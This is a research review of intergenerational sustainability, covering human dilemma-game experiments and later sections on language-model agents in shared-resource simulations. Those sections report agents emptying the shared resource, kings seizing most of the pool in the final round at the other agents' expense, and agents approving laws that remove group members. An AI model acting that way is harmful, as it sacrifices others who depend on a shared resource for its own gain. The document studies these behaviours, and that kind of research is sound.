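Some people may protect a resource because it will produce more if it lasts, without minding who benefits. In *People prefer joint outcome prosocial resource distribution towards future others*, Inoue, Himichi and colleagues (2021) looked for this preference among 824 Japanese adults aged 30 to 49. Participants repeatedly divided imaginary points between themselves and a stranger. In a typical question, they could take 350 and give the stranger 200, take 300 and give 300, or take 300 and give 400. A fourth option, which hardly anyone preferred, maximised their lead over the stranger. Some participants imagined a stranger living 40 years from now, and some imagined themselves 40 years older.

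| Participant and stranger | Put themselves first | Preferred equality | Preferred the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the present | 24 | 149 | 26 |
| Participant now, stranger in 40 years | 22 | 88 | 87 |
| Participant in 40 years, stranger now | 42 | 76 | 74 |
| Both in 40 years | 24 | 110 | 64 |

More than three times as many people preferred the largest total when the stranger lived in the future. Participants were more willing to let a future stranger end up with more than they did, but this required no sacrifice, because the participant received 300 whether the stranger received 300 or 400. About the same number of people put themselves first in both cases (24 and 22), so there is no sign that participants would give up more for a future stranger.

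The third row suggests that this has as much to do with distance in time as with the future. When participants imagined themselves in 40 years and the stranger in the present, 74 chose the largest total, even though this gave the extra points to the person in the earlier period. People may want equality mainly with those living at the same time. Inoue and colleagues interpret the results as a tendency to save more for the future, and point out that more people put themselves first when they were the ones in the future. Both tendencies may have affected the choices.

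A game can separate a wish for the largest total from concern for later people by changing how much a sacrifice produces. Someone who wants the largest total weighs all payoffs equally, so she holds back if and only if later users gain more than her generation loses. In the points version of the dilemma game in Imada and colleagues' experiment, she has no reason to prefer either option, because she and a single successor who takes the larger payment earn 6,300 points between them whichever she chooses. A wish for the largest total therefore can't explain why people treated successors from their own group better, and it probably played little part in the choices of anyone who thought of only one successor.

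### Speaking for people who are absent

Some experiments try to represent later people in present decisions. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these, a dilemma game at a Japanese university. Groups of three students had ten minutes to choose between ¥3,600 and ¥2,700, and choosing the larger amount reduced what later groups could get by ¥900. In some groups, one member, the "imaginary future person", had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although that member's pay still depended on what the present group chose. The sustainable option, ¥2,700, was chosen by 28% of ordinary groups and 60% of groups with an imaginary future person.

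The role may bring out concern that people already have. They may care about later groups but not think about them unless someone raises the subject. Or people may infer from the role what the experimenter would like them to do.

What the member with the role says doesn't show whether she cares about later groups, because a person who has agreed to speak for them will probably do so whatever her own views are. The other two members had no such instruction, and 54% of them favoured the sustainable option by the end of the discussion, compared with 28% of people in ordinary groups. That makes simple obedience less likely, but they had just heard someone argue for later groups on the experimenter's instructions, which was a strong hint about what the experimenter thought was important.

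The role also worked best in groups with less concern to uncover. Before they left, the students took a test of how they would share money with a stranger. Among groups whose three members had all shared generously, about half chose the sustainable option, whether or not one member played an imaginary future person. The role made sustainable choices more common in groups with fewer generous members. Generous people may not need reminding, so the role could still work by uncovering concern that people already have. But each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, and there were only 12 chains, so these comparisons rest on less evidence than the same number of independent groups would provide.

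Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, tested perspective-taking without discussion. Each of 97 students played alone in 36 situations, only one of which counted for money. Some first imagined being the next person in line and stated which option they would want the present player to choose, then decided from their own position. These students chose the sustainable option 44.5% of the time, compared with 33.7% for students who decided straight away. By chance, the perspective-taking group included fewer generous people. After adjusting for this, Shahen and colleagues estimate the effect at about 16 percentage points, though with so few players it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27.

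The situations differed in how much a selfish choice would damage later payments. Among students who decided straight away, the estimated share choosing the sustainable option fell from 41% to 27% when the damage was large compared with the money available. Among those who had taken the next person's perspective, it stayed between 44% and 47%.

Steady choices fit the formula and may reflect concern for later players. In this game, a player gives up exactly as much as she adds to each later player's options. If the damage doubles, the sacrifice and the gain both double, so a player with a fixed β who counts the same number of successors has no reason to change her choice. But a player who has just asked someone else to choose the sustainable option may also choose it herself, whatever the amounts, to avoid looking like a hypocrite. Shahen and colleagues suggest that players felt this kind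 of conflict, or that imagining the next person's position increased their empathy, but they didn't test either explanation. A test could have players imagine the next person's position without making a request. If the effect disappeared, consistency would be the more likely explanation.

Results outside these games are mixed. Kuo and colleagues surveyed people in Taiwan about climate policy and asked half of them to answer questions as members of a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%. The respondents answered online and didn't have to pay the tax, but Kuo and colleagues still attribute the effect partly to social pressure. They also report that the method didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations and had little effect in Bangladeshi cities. In *Responsibility to future generations*, prompting people to feel responsible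 for later generations changed what they said about their environmental behaviour but had only a small effect on what they donated.

Other exercises combine several motives. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which covers 63 countries, participants wrote a letter for a young child to read as an adult in about 2055. They described what they were doing to protect the planet and how they wanted later generations to remember them. Anyone who behaves better after writing such a letter could be thinking of the child or of their own reputation. Testori and Lo Iacono's experiment has a similar problem, because groups learned about their successors and about a target at the same time.

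Imaginary future people probably remind some players of a concern they already have. But the effects are largest when someone has just argued for the sustainable option or asked for it, and smallest when people have to give away their own money in private, so much of the effect seems to come from what players think others expect of them.

### Who would protect later users outside the laboratory?

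Self-interest can lead people to protect a resource for as long as they expect to need it. Appeals to "our children" may extend that protection by a generation or two. Chang and colleagues warn that such appeals could backfire when success depends on millions of strangers, since people may decide that the resource won't last long enough for their own family to benefit. They base this on a game in which students had a 50% chance of another round. That chance matches the genetic relatedness between parent and child but, as they acknowledge, probably doesn't capture how parents feel about their children.

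Group loyalty could preserve a village forest, because its future users are the villagers' descendants. Such loyalty offers much less protection to people who live elsewhere. Imada and colleagues suggest that campaigns about the danger to places such as Tuvalu may even discourage people from acting if the benefits seem to go to foreigners. They propose presenting climate change as a local problem, which might persuade more people to act but would do little for later users whose interests conflict with local people's.

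Reputation has an advantage over both, since contemporaries can reward restraint on behalf of people who don't exist yet. A government could use this by publishing how much each company or household contributes. Reputation protects later people only while contemporaries admire restraint and can see who shows it. Going by the ratings that Inoue, Mifune and Saijo collected, a politician who asked others to make sacrifices for the future but avoided them personally would get no credit.

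A person who gives because it feels good (the "warm glow" motive) will keep giving when nobody is watching and when the beneficiaries are strangers. But she may give the same amount whether her restraint protects one successor or a million, and she may stop once she feels she has done her part. An official who speaks for future people could press for more restraint, but only as long as the present generation keeps the post and listens to whoever holds it.

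Only concern and a preference for the largest total make people show more restraint when more later users are at risk, and neither guarantees restraint. Someone who wants the largest total will sacrifice a small later group if the present generation gains enough, and someone who gives later users' gains a weight (β) of 0.05 will hold back only if those gains are at least 20 times what she gives up. In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, people who allocated more to later generations also tended strongly to favour climate policies. This is encouraging, but someone who mainly wanted to appear considerate could have given both answers.

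## Shared-resource simulations with language-model agents

Since 2024, researchers have run shared-resource games in which language models replace people. Each player is an agent, a program that sends a language model the rules and recent events and carries out the decision in its reply. These games are easier to repeat than experiments with people, and the agents write out their reasons before they act. But in the main simulations the same agents play every round, so no later group inherits the resource.

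### A month at the lake

In Piatti and colleagues' GovSim fishery, five agents receive identical rules and privately choose how much to catch at the start of each month. A mayor then announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat, where they can propose limits, make promises or complain. Each agent also records notes for later months. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, or die out if fewer than 5 tons are left.

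A full lake of 100 tons can supply five agents with 10 tons each every month, but taking slightly more soon depletes it. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. After a second month at 12 tons each, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents want in the third month. The agents hold a discussion after each month's catch, so they have two chances to notice the decline and agree on a lower limit. If they each take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake before their first discussion.

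Piatti and colleagues used the same arithmetic in a story about shepherds who share a pasture and another about factory owners who pollute a river. They recorded how many months each group's resource lasted (survival time) and the share of runs in which it lasted all 12 (survival rate). They also measured how much the agents earned, how equal their earnings were, how close the total came to the largest sustainable harvest, and how often agents exceeded the sustainable limit.

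### The scores of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each of the three stories five times with each model. An agent that always took its sustainable share would finish with 120 units.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival time in months | Average gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6.6 | 62 |
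| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | None | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

With most of the models, the agents usually destroyed the resource in the first month, before they had talked to one another. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models' agents from talking, overuse rose by a little over 20%. More than half of what agents said in the discussions was negotiation, nearly all the rest was information, and only about 1% was excuses or rebukes. GPT-4-turbo sorted the remarks into these categories, and a human reader agreed with it 72% of the time, so these shares are approximate. Talk probably helps because the same agents meet again and can check each other's promises against the mayor's next report.

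In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined them. The newcomer had instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, and it didn't know what they had agreed. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average gain fell from 66 units to 35. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others talked to it.

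The newcomer's selfish instructions may not account for all the damage. Four agents can each take 12.5 tons a month from a full lake, but five can take only 10 each, so the founders would have had to cut back even for a considerate newcomer that didn't know their habits. The newcomer is GovSim's closest equivalent to a later user, because it joins a lake that others have looked after. But the founders are still fishing there, as in the overlapping games that Chermak and Krause ran with people, so they had been saving fish for themselves as well.

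### How later models do

Newer models have since overtaken those scored in 2024. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the then-new DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish from running out for 12 months in every run. The smaller models used up the fish in the first or second month. These results are consistent with GPT-4o's earlier score of 53.3%, which also covers the pasture and the river, where models generally did worse.

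Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group. Five GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month, but with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake lasted all year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, it lasted all year in one run in three, and with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents in the group of five, it never did. The GPT-4o-mini agents took too much at first and cut back after the others explained the problem. One that had caught 20 tons agreed to take 10 if everyone else did the same, much like a conditional cooperator in the human games.

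Changing the story also made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini agents playing housemates who had to clear away rubbish at their own expense kept the house going for 12 months, although Curvo and colleagues consider this task mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Translating the fishery's instructions into Japanese had little effect.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gives results for newer models in a fishery with an extra rule: each agent needs 7 tons a month. An agent can cover a shortfall from savings, but once those run out it leaves the game for good. The table shows the five runs per model in which fish were plentiful and agents could talk but not make laws.

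| Model | Lake lasted 12 months | Lake lasted and nobody starved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The lake lasted in 29 of the 40 runs, or 72.5%. That is a higher rate than any model achieved in 2024, but the game is different, and five runs per model are too few to rank a model that scored 4 above one that scored 3. Mistral Large 3 was unusual in that most of its agents starved even though the lake could have fed them all. Its groups never caught more than the sustainable total, but on average fewer than two of the five agents were still in the game at the end.

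Researchers also continue to use GovSim with older models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The models in all these studies are smaller or older than the strongest ones now available, so we can't tell from their scores how the strongest ones would do.

### Who goes hungry when the lake is empty

Agents that empty the lake in GovSim have no fish to catch the next month, and nobody outside the group loses anything. Survival can therefore reflect self-interest, so the survival rate is not a reliable measure of how much a model cares about the future. Piatti and colleagues note that even a purely selfish agent that wants the highest long-term reward has to weigh what it takes now against what it can take later. Every agent has that long-term goal, and a group that holds back all year earns six times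 as much as one that empties the lake at once.

When the resource collapses in GovSim, the agents have failed at their own task rather than enriched themselves at the expense of people who come later. They may have miscalculated, distrusted one another or acted before they could agree on a limit. GovSim can therefore give a selfish model a better score than one that cares about later users. Suppose one model cares only about itself, but plans well, expects the others to do the same, and keeps the lake full for 12 months. Another model would give up a great deal for later users but doesn't realize that 12 tons each is too much, and its lake is empty by the third month.

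A model that can't sustain a lake's fish stock for its own use probably won't sustain one for strangers, so a low score is a bad sign for anyone who might depend on such a model. But better planning, or a chance to talk before the first catch, might raise the score without changing how much weight the model gives to anyone else's interests.

Very cautious fishing is no better evidence of concern. In the reproduction, GPT-4o agents caught an average of 71 tons each over the year when they could have caught 120. The lake holds at most 100 tons, so leaving more than 50 at the end of a month gains nothing, and much of this restraint helped nobody. The agents may have had a habit of moderation, like the people in Montpellier who left half the pool when no one was coming after them. Such a habit could benefit any later users, but the agents would not be acting for their sake.

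### Elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to a six-round version of GovSim with unpredictable resource growth. Each leader's instructions include a set of values. A prosocial leader aims for the highest reward for the group, an altruistic one does so even at its own expense, an individualistic one looks after itself, and a competitive one also tries to keep the others' rewards down. In groups with elections, four candidates propose plans before each catch and the remaining agents choose among them.

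Across all the simulations, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer and earned 55.4% more than groups without leaders. The table shows the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest.

| Leader | Survival rate | Average number of rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.9 |
| Always competitive | 0% | 1.1 |
| Always individualistic | 40% | 3.2 |
| Always altruistic | 80% | 5.2 |
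| Always prosocial | 90% | 5.8 |
| Elected | 63% | 4.5 |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than the average elected one, but elections let groups avoid a bad leader. Voters seldom chose competitive candidates, and they had good reason not to, since they would go short themselves if the resource ran out.

The vote was also less binding than median voting in the human experiments, because every agent still chose its own catch in private and the winner's plan was only advice. The plan may have helped partly because the group received it before the first catch, when agents in the original GovSim have not yet spoken. In groups with elections, four of the eight agents were candidates, and some of them were instructed to put the group first. The experimenters' instructions may therefore partly explain why these groups survived longer.

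### Laws that the agents write

In Rehm's experiment, the votes are binding. After each month's discussion, agents can propose laws written as short computer programs, which might cap catches, share out savings or remove a member from the group. The software runs each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law applies every month until the agents change or repeal it.

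When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that got through 12 months without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. The increase was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six such comparisons. The change also varied by model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rising from no successes in five runs to four and Mistral Small 4 falling from three to one.

Of these simulations, this one most resembles the human vote of 2014, since in both a majority can restrain a greedy minority. But those people voted to give up money for strangers, whereas even a selfish agent has a reason to vote for a cap on catches, because the cap protects its own supply of fish. Rehm's result therefore can't show whether agents would vote, as people did, to protect someone who has no vote.

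Rehm also ran a version in which the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 tons a month, enough for four of the five agents. Laws hardly helped in this version. One group in 40 avoided starvation when agents could make laws, compared with none when they could not. Agents often proposed removing members, but across all versions they passed only 1.6% of the proposals that named whom to remove, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

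Groups did better when the agents could reason at greater length or started with a shared reserve of 100 units. In each case, 11 of 40 groups succeeded. The groups that reasoned longer succeeded by removing members, and nearly all the successful groups with a reserve relied on sharing. If the agents kept the lake healthy, it fell short by at most 7 tons a month, so the reserve could have fed everyone for the whole game. Scarcity alone therefore can't explain why the other 29 groups with a reserve failed.

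A follow-up tests more directly how agents treat those who will be harmed later. Rehm took one removal law from an earlier run and varied when it would take effect. Agents approved it 8.3% of the time when it removed a named member at once, and 54.7% of the time when it would remove somebody in a later round. Anonymity explains little of this difference, because immediately removing one unnamed agent got only 15% approval. Most voters had noticed the removal, since two thirds of them mentioned it when explaining their votes on the delayed version.

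These agents may give less weight to future harm, as people sometimes do, or they may care just as much about future victims but accept the risk in return for a rule that might save the group. A law that takes effect only under certain conditions may never remove anyone, and if it does, the victim could be any of the five, including the voter. The victims were also present and had a vote, unlike the later users in the human games.

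Agents' willingness to leave the group depended heavily on wording. When fish were scarcest, they accepted their own removal 34% of the time. This rose to 91% when Rehm added a note about their duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when Rehm instead added a note instructing them to act in their own interest. Because the rate varied so much, no single figure can describe how much weight these models give to others.

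### One agent with power over the pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent the kind of one-sided power over its contemporaries that earlier generations have over later ones. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. An agent earns a third of each dollar it takes, and each of the four earns a quarter of each dollar that remains. An agent that leaves a dollar therefore loses about 8 cents that round, while the other three gain 75 cents between them. An agent whose weight on the others' earnings, α, is above one ninth would leave the money even in the last round.

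When all four agents had equal power and could take up to $30 each, five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going in every run. One of them was GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in a month in the reproduction of GovSim. In another version, one agent was a king who could take any amount of what the other three left in the pool. Only GPT-4o kept the pool going in every run of this version, while o3 did so in two runs out of five and the other four models never did. When Borah retested two of the models with neutral labels in place of "king" and "peasant", the results hardly changed, so those agents were not just role-playing tyrants.

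The kings often harmed themselves too. With equal power, each GPT-5 agent earned about $231 over the whole game. With a GPT-5 king, the pool lasted fewer than four rounds and the average agent earned $46. Earnings were so even that the king probably earned no more than about $55. When Borah limited the king to $30 a round, the pool again lasted all 12 rounds.

Borah's agents also know how many rounds remain, whereas the GovSim instructions do not mention a final month. GPT-4o kings took about $15 a round through round 11 and about $75 in round 12. They explained that they no longer needed to think about sustainability, and the other agents gave the same reason for taking more. Human readers classed 90% of a sample of the GPT-4o kings' explanations as prosocial, meaning that the explanations took others' welfare into account. But one would also expect a king who wants to use the pool again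 to talk about keeping it healthy for everyone.

Taking the $75 gained a king $6.25 and cost each of the other three agents $18.75. An agent that understood this and had an α above one ninth would not have taken the money. The last round is therefore evidence of weak loyalty to contemporaries. It also suggests that the earlier restraint was mostly planning and that the kings, unlike many people in Montpellier, had no habit of leaving some of the pool untouched. No other group was waiting for the pool, so we can't infer that the kings would have taken the $75 if one had been.

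### Groups of hundreds

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. To make groups this large practical, they had each model write strategies in advance and turn them into programs, which then played without further use of the model. They instructed the models to serve the group when writing half of the strategies and to be selfish when writing the other half. In their common-pool game, players choose between a small and a large harvest in each of 20 rounds. The pool refills completely if everyone takes the small harvest and is emptied at once if everyone takes the large one.

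Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two instructions, and tended to copy users with higher earnings. They scored the results from 0% for the lowest possible total earnings to 100% for the highest. When users played in groups of four, the population settled at a score of 91%, with 44% of users selfish. In groups of 64, it settled at 15%, with 81% selfish. A player in a group of four bears about a quarter of the damage from its own overuse, but in a group of 64 it bears hardly any. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperative players, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

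A group can score 100% in this game only by taking the small harvest for 19 rounds and the large one in the twentieth, which empties the pool. If everyone also took the small harvest in the last round, the pool would refill for whoever came next and the group would score about 95%. Leaving anything in the pool at the end lowers the score, which makes sense in a game with no later users but would penalise concern for them if there were any.

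Willis and colleagues ran 2,000 cycles of playing and copying, and they call each cycle a generation. Unlike in the human experiments, every game starts with a full pool, and each generation passes on its choice of model and instruction. Vallinder and Hughes used the word similarly in a December 2024 study, in which successive populations of language-model agents inherited strategies for the Donor Game, where one player can give something up so that another gains more. Generous strategies can spread through such a population because they earn more and later agents adopt them, even if no agent gives anything up for its successors.

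## Why language-model agents deplete shared resources

An agent may empty a shared lake of fish because it does not foresee the collapse, in which case information should help. It may foresee the collapse but expect the others to cause it anyway, in which case a reason to trust them should help. It may be following a cue in its instructions, and rewording them should then change its choice. Or it may care more about fish now than about anything the lake could provide later, in which case none of these remedies should have much effect.

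### What agents can calculate and what they choose

To find out why most models failed in GovSim, Piatti and colleagues gave them four tests of 150 questions each. In one test, the models had to predict how much of the resource would be left the next month if everyone took a given amount. In two others, they had to give the most that each person could take without shrinking the stock, and one of these included the assumption that everyone took the same amount. In the last test, the models had to choose how much they would take, and any amount up to the sustainable limit counted as correct.

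All four scores were closely related to how long a model's groups kept the resource going. Scores for calculating the limit without the hint accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models, and scores on the last test accounted for 92%. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models fail because they can't work out the long-term effects of their actions. The 92% is weak support for this, because the last test is almost the same task as the simulation, so a model that takes too much in one will naturally take too much in the other. The remaining tests do measure calculation, but models that calculate well tend to be better at most other things too, and those other abilities could also explain why their groups last longer.

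Results for individual models are more informative. Piatti and colleagues also ran GovSim after telling each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" The table shows results for the fishery. The first column is for the test in which models were told to assume equal catches.

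| Model | Calculated the limit correctly | Chose a sustainable catch | Months the lake lasted | Months with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9% | 0% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 1% | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 4% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 53% | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Claude 3 Haiku fits the explanation well. It could rarely calculate the limit, and its groups kept fish in the lake all year once they were given it. Llama-3-70B doesn't fit. It calculated the limit every time when asked, but it didn't use that ability when deciding how much to fish, and it chose a sustainable catch only 4% of the time.

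The added sentence lengthened survival by an average of four months across the models and stories. However, Curvo and colleagues found that it improved the results of Llama 3 models in the fishery but not those of Llama 2 models or Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Does the added sentence state a fact or a norm?

An agent could reasonably infer from the sentence that it is supposed to stay within the limit. Read literally, the sentence is a prediction, and it contains no instruction to take less and no claim that taking more would be wrong. But someone chose to mention this fact rather than, for example, how much an agent could earn by taking 60 tons.

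GPT-4o's results suggest that the sentence's factual content matters. Without the sentence, GPT-4o agents sustained the fish stock but caught an average of only 71 tons each. With it, they caught 117, close to the sustainable maximum. A norm of restraint alone is unlikely to have made them catch more. They had apparently been leaving a safety margin that they no longer needed once they knew the limit.

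For Llama-3-70B in the fishery, the sentence must have done something other than supply a missing calculation. It may have drawn the model's attention to the limit at the right moment, or made staying within the limit seem expected. It also gave all five agents the same number, which could have helped them settle on equal catches before they talked.

The same model behaved differently in the story about shepherds. It calculated the limit correctly 97% of the time and predicted next month's grass correctly 76% of the time, yet its groups destroyed the pasture in the first month of every run, with or without the sentence. The pasture version of the sentence is awkwardly worded, which may have weakened its effect. But these agents had the relevant fact and could do the arithmetic, so ignorance doesn't convincingly explain why they destroyed the pasture.

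The sentence therefore supplies a fact and probably suggests a norm, and GovSim can't measure their effects separately. The difference would matter to later users, because an agent that uses the limit only to protect its own future catch has no reason to respect it in its last month, whereas one that treats it as a norm still might.

### Agents that think about the future

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, tried to change how agents think without telling them a limit. They used a 12-item psychological questionnaire about whether people act for immediate or distant results. In one version, they added the questionnaire's long-term statements to the agents' instructions. In the other, they left the instructions unchanged and used a form of steering. They recorded the model's internal activity as it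 processed long-term and short-term statements, found the main direction in which the two sets of activity differed, and added a multiple of that direction while the model made decisions.

One experiment tested two agents in a game with two apple patches. At each step, the chance that an apple grows back in a patch equals the share of the patch's apples still there, so a patch with four of its five apples has an 80% chance and a patch with one has 20%. Agents whose only goal was to earn as much as possible soon stripped both patches. Agents with the long-term statements waited when apples were scarce, or went to check the other patch.

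Stronger steering delayed depletion further but didn't always raise earnings, because the agents began leaving apples they could safely have picked. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a gap between considering the future and making good strategic decisions. They found another sign of this gap when they gave the agents general advice on avoiding invalid moves and irreversible mistakes. For agents with the long-term statements, the advice raised the pair's joint earnings by the equivalent of about six apples with one model and nine with another. For the self-interested agents, it added fewer than two apples with the first model and nothing with the second.

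Steering also worked in simulations similar to GovSim. Steered groups of Llama-3-70B agents lasted an average of seven rounds in the fishery, nine in the pasture and ten by the river. Stating the limit had not helped Llama-3-70B in the pasture. The two set-ups were not identical, but the contrast suggests that this model's problem was more a failure to act with the future in mind than a lack of information about it.

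A high score on the questionnaire doesn't establish concern for later users, since someone can score highly by making sacrifices for their own career. The steered agents also talked more about sustainability, so the intervention may have encouraged a norm of sustainability as well as longer-term thinking.

### An energy reserve that selfish agents could have kept

Agents may also deplete a resource because they can't rely on one another. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game where four agents share an energy reserve. Each agent has its own battery and is instructed to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. The agents can't talk to each other or see what the others have drawn, and they don't know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

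After using its own daytime surplus, each agent still needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, or 11 kWh for the group. The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts at 30. If it contains S, it renews each day by

rS(1 − S/60),

where r is the growth rate. Renewal is fastest at 30 kWh. In the scarcest version it peaks at 9.17 kWh a day, falls to about 5 kWh when the reserve is down to 10, and stops when the reserve is empty.

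At the peak, the group is short by only 1.83 kWh a round. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the agents could keep it level if each cut about 0.46 kWh from its nightly use of 10 kWh. Once the reserve is empty, each agent has to cut or buy all 2.75 kWh, at least six times as much.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to check whether restraint was feasible and worthwhile. In one, a planner chooses a common policy that gives the whole group the best service over time. In the other, each agent looks after only itself. Both benchmarks multiply the value of service by a fixed weight for every round of delay. With a weight of 0.95, service 12 rounds ahead counts for 54% as much as service now, and with 0.90 it counts for 28%.

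The table shows the reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it renews fastest. A shortfall of 0.5 means the reserve averaged 50% below that level.

| Demand relative to peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish benchmark, weight 0.90 | Selfish benchmark, weight 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
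| 120% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

The planner benchmark with a weight of 0.95 also had no shortfall at any level of demand. In the scarcest version, 29 of 30 groups of models effectively emptied the reserve. Carelessness alone does not explain this, because the models kept the reserve healthy when renewal could cover their demand.

Three measures tracked the effects of this later in the run: how much electricity the agents had to draw from the grid, how long and how far the charge fell below a safe minimum, and how much storage capacity was lost. All three rose sharply under scarcity. The agents drew between 93% and 99% of the grid electricity in the second half of the run, after early requests had drained the reserve. The same four agents bear these later effects, so β does not apply here, as in GovSim.

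Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result a coordination failure, but acknowledge that limited planning or a poor understanding of renewal could also produce it. In their selfish benchmark, patient agents could keep the reserve without an agreement, because restraint was in each agent's own interest if the others also held back. This makes coordination failure a less obvious explanation. But if an agent expects the others to drain the reserve, restraint may no longer be in its interest. The benchmark doesn't rule out a second equilibrium in which everyone drains the reserve, and the researchers didn't ask the agents what they expected.

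The weight on later service can also represent the chance that the run continues, so 0.90 implies an expected length of ten rounds and 0.95 implies 20. The three models' shortfalls match selfish benchmarks with weights between about 0.90 and 0.92. Agents that valued the future fully but guessed the run would last 10 to 12 rounds could therefore have drained the reserve just as an impatient agent would.

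More time to reason cut Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest version from 0.46 to 0.10 but didn't significantly change GPT's or Grok's. Extra reasoning gives an agent no new information about the other agents, so poor planning probably explains much of Gemini's depletion. The result doesn't favour any one explanation for the other two models' depletion.

GovSim gives mixed evidence on whether agents need to communicate to coordinate. Without communication, the better models' groups survived about one month less on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o seems to need communication in the river scenario, where its groups' average survival fell from 9.2 months to 2.4 without it, but not in the lake scenario, where its groups lasted 12 months either way.

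### The same payoffs in different words

GovSim's three stories are mathematically identical, but changing the story could reverse the ranking of the models. GovSim ran each model five times on each story.

| Runs that lasted 12 months | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents only have to track fish, rather than both sheep and grass. That may be true for the GPT models, but Claude 3 Opus did best in the sheep scenario.

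Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, made a much smaller change by adding a line with a number already filled in, followed by one of four sentences about that number. They told seven models that each was in a group of four and could extract between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. The group earns the most if each member takes about 11.5 tokens, but selfish players would each take about 18.4. They also used a contribution game, in which players keep most of their money only if the group gives at least 60 units in total.

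They measured how much the pre-filled number increased a model's probability of choosing that number. The table gives the average increase in percentage points.

| What the sentence told the model | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| The number is pre-selected, but you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| The number is pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| The number is a default, but select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
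| The system suggests this number | 70 | 32 |

Some models' choices changed greatly depending on the sentence. When the number was 26, which is far more than even a selfish player should take, Qwen3.5-9B chose it 27% of the time with the first sentence, 90% with the second and never with the third. Other models' choices varied less. GPT-5.1 chose 26 at least 92% of the time with all four sentences.

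A pre-filled 11 reduced the models' average extraction by 5.5 tokens, and a pre-filled 23 raised it by 3.3. The difference between the two, almost nine tokens, is larger than the seven-token gap between selfish play and what is best for the group. Someone who saw only the version with 11 could easily attribute the default's effect to the model being cooperative. People in a similar experiment also moved towards the pre-filled number in their first round, by 1.5 tokens for 11 and 5.4 for 23.

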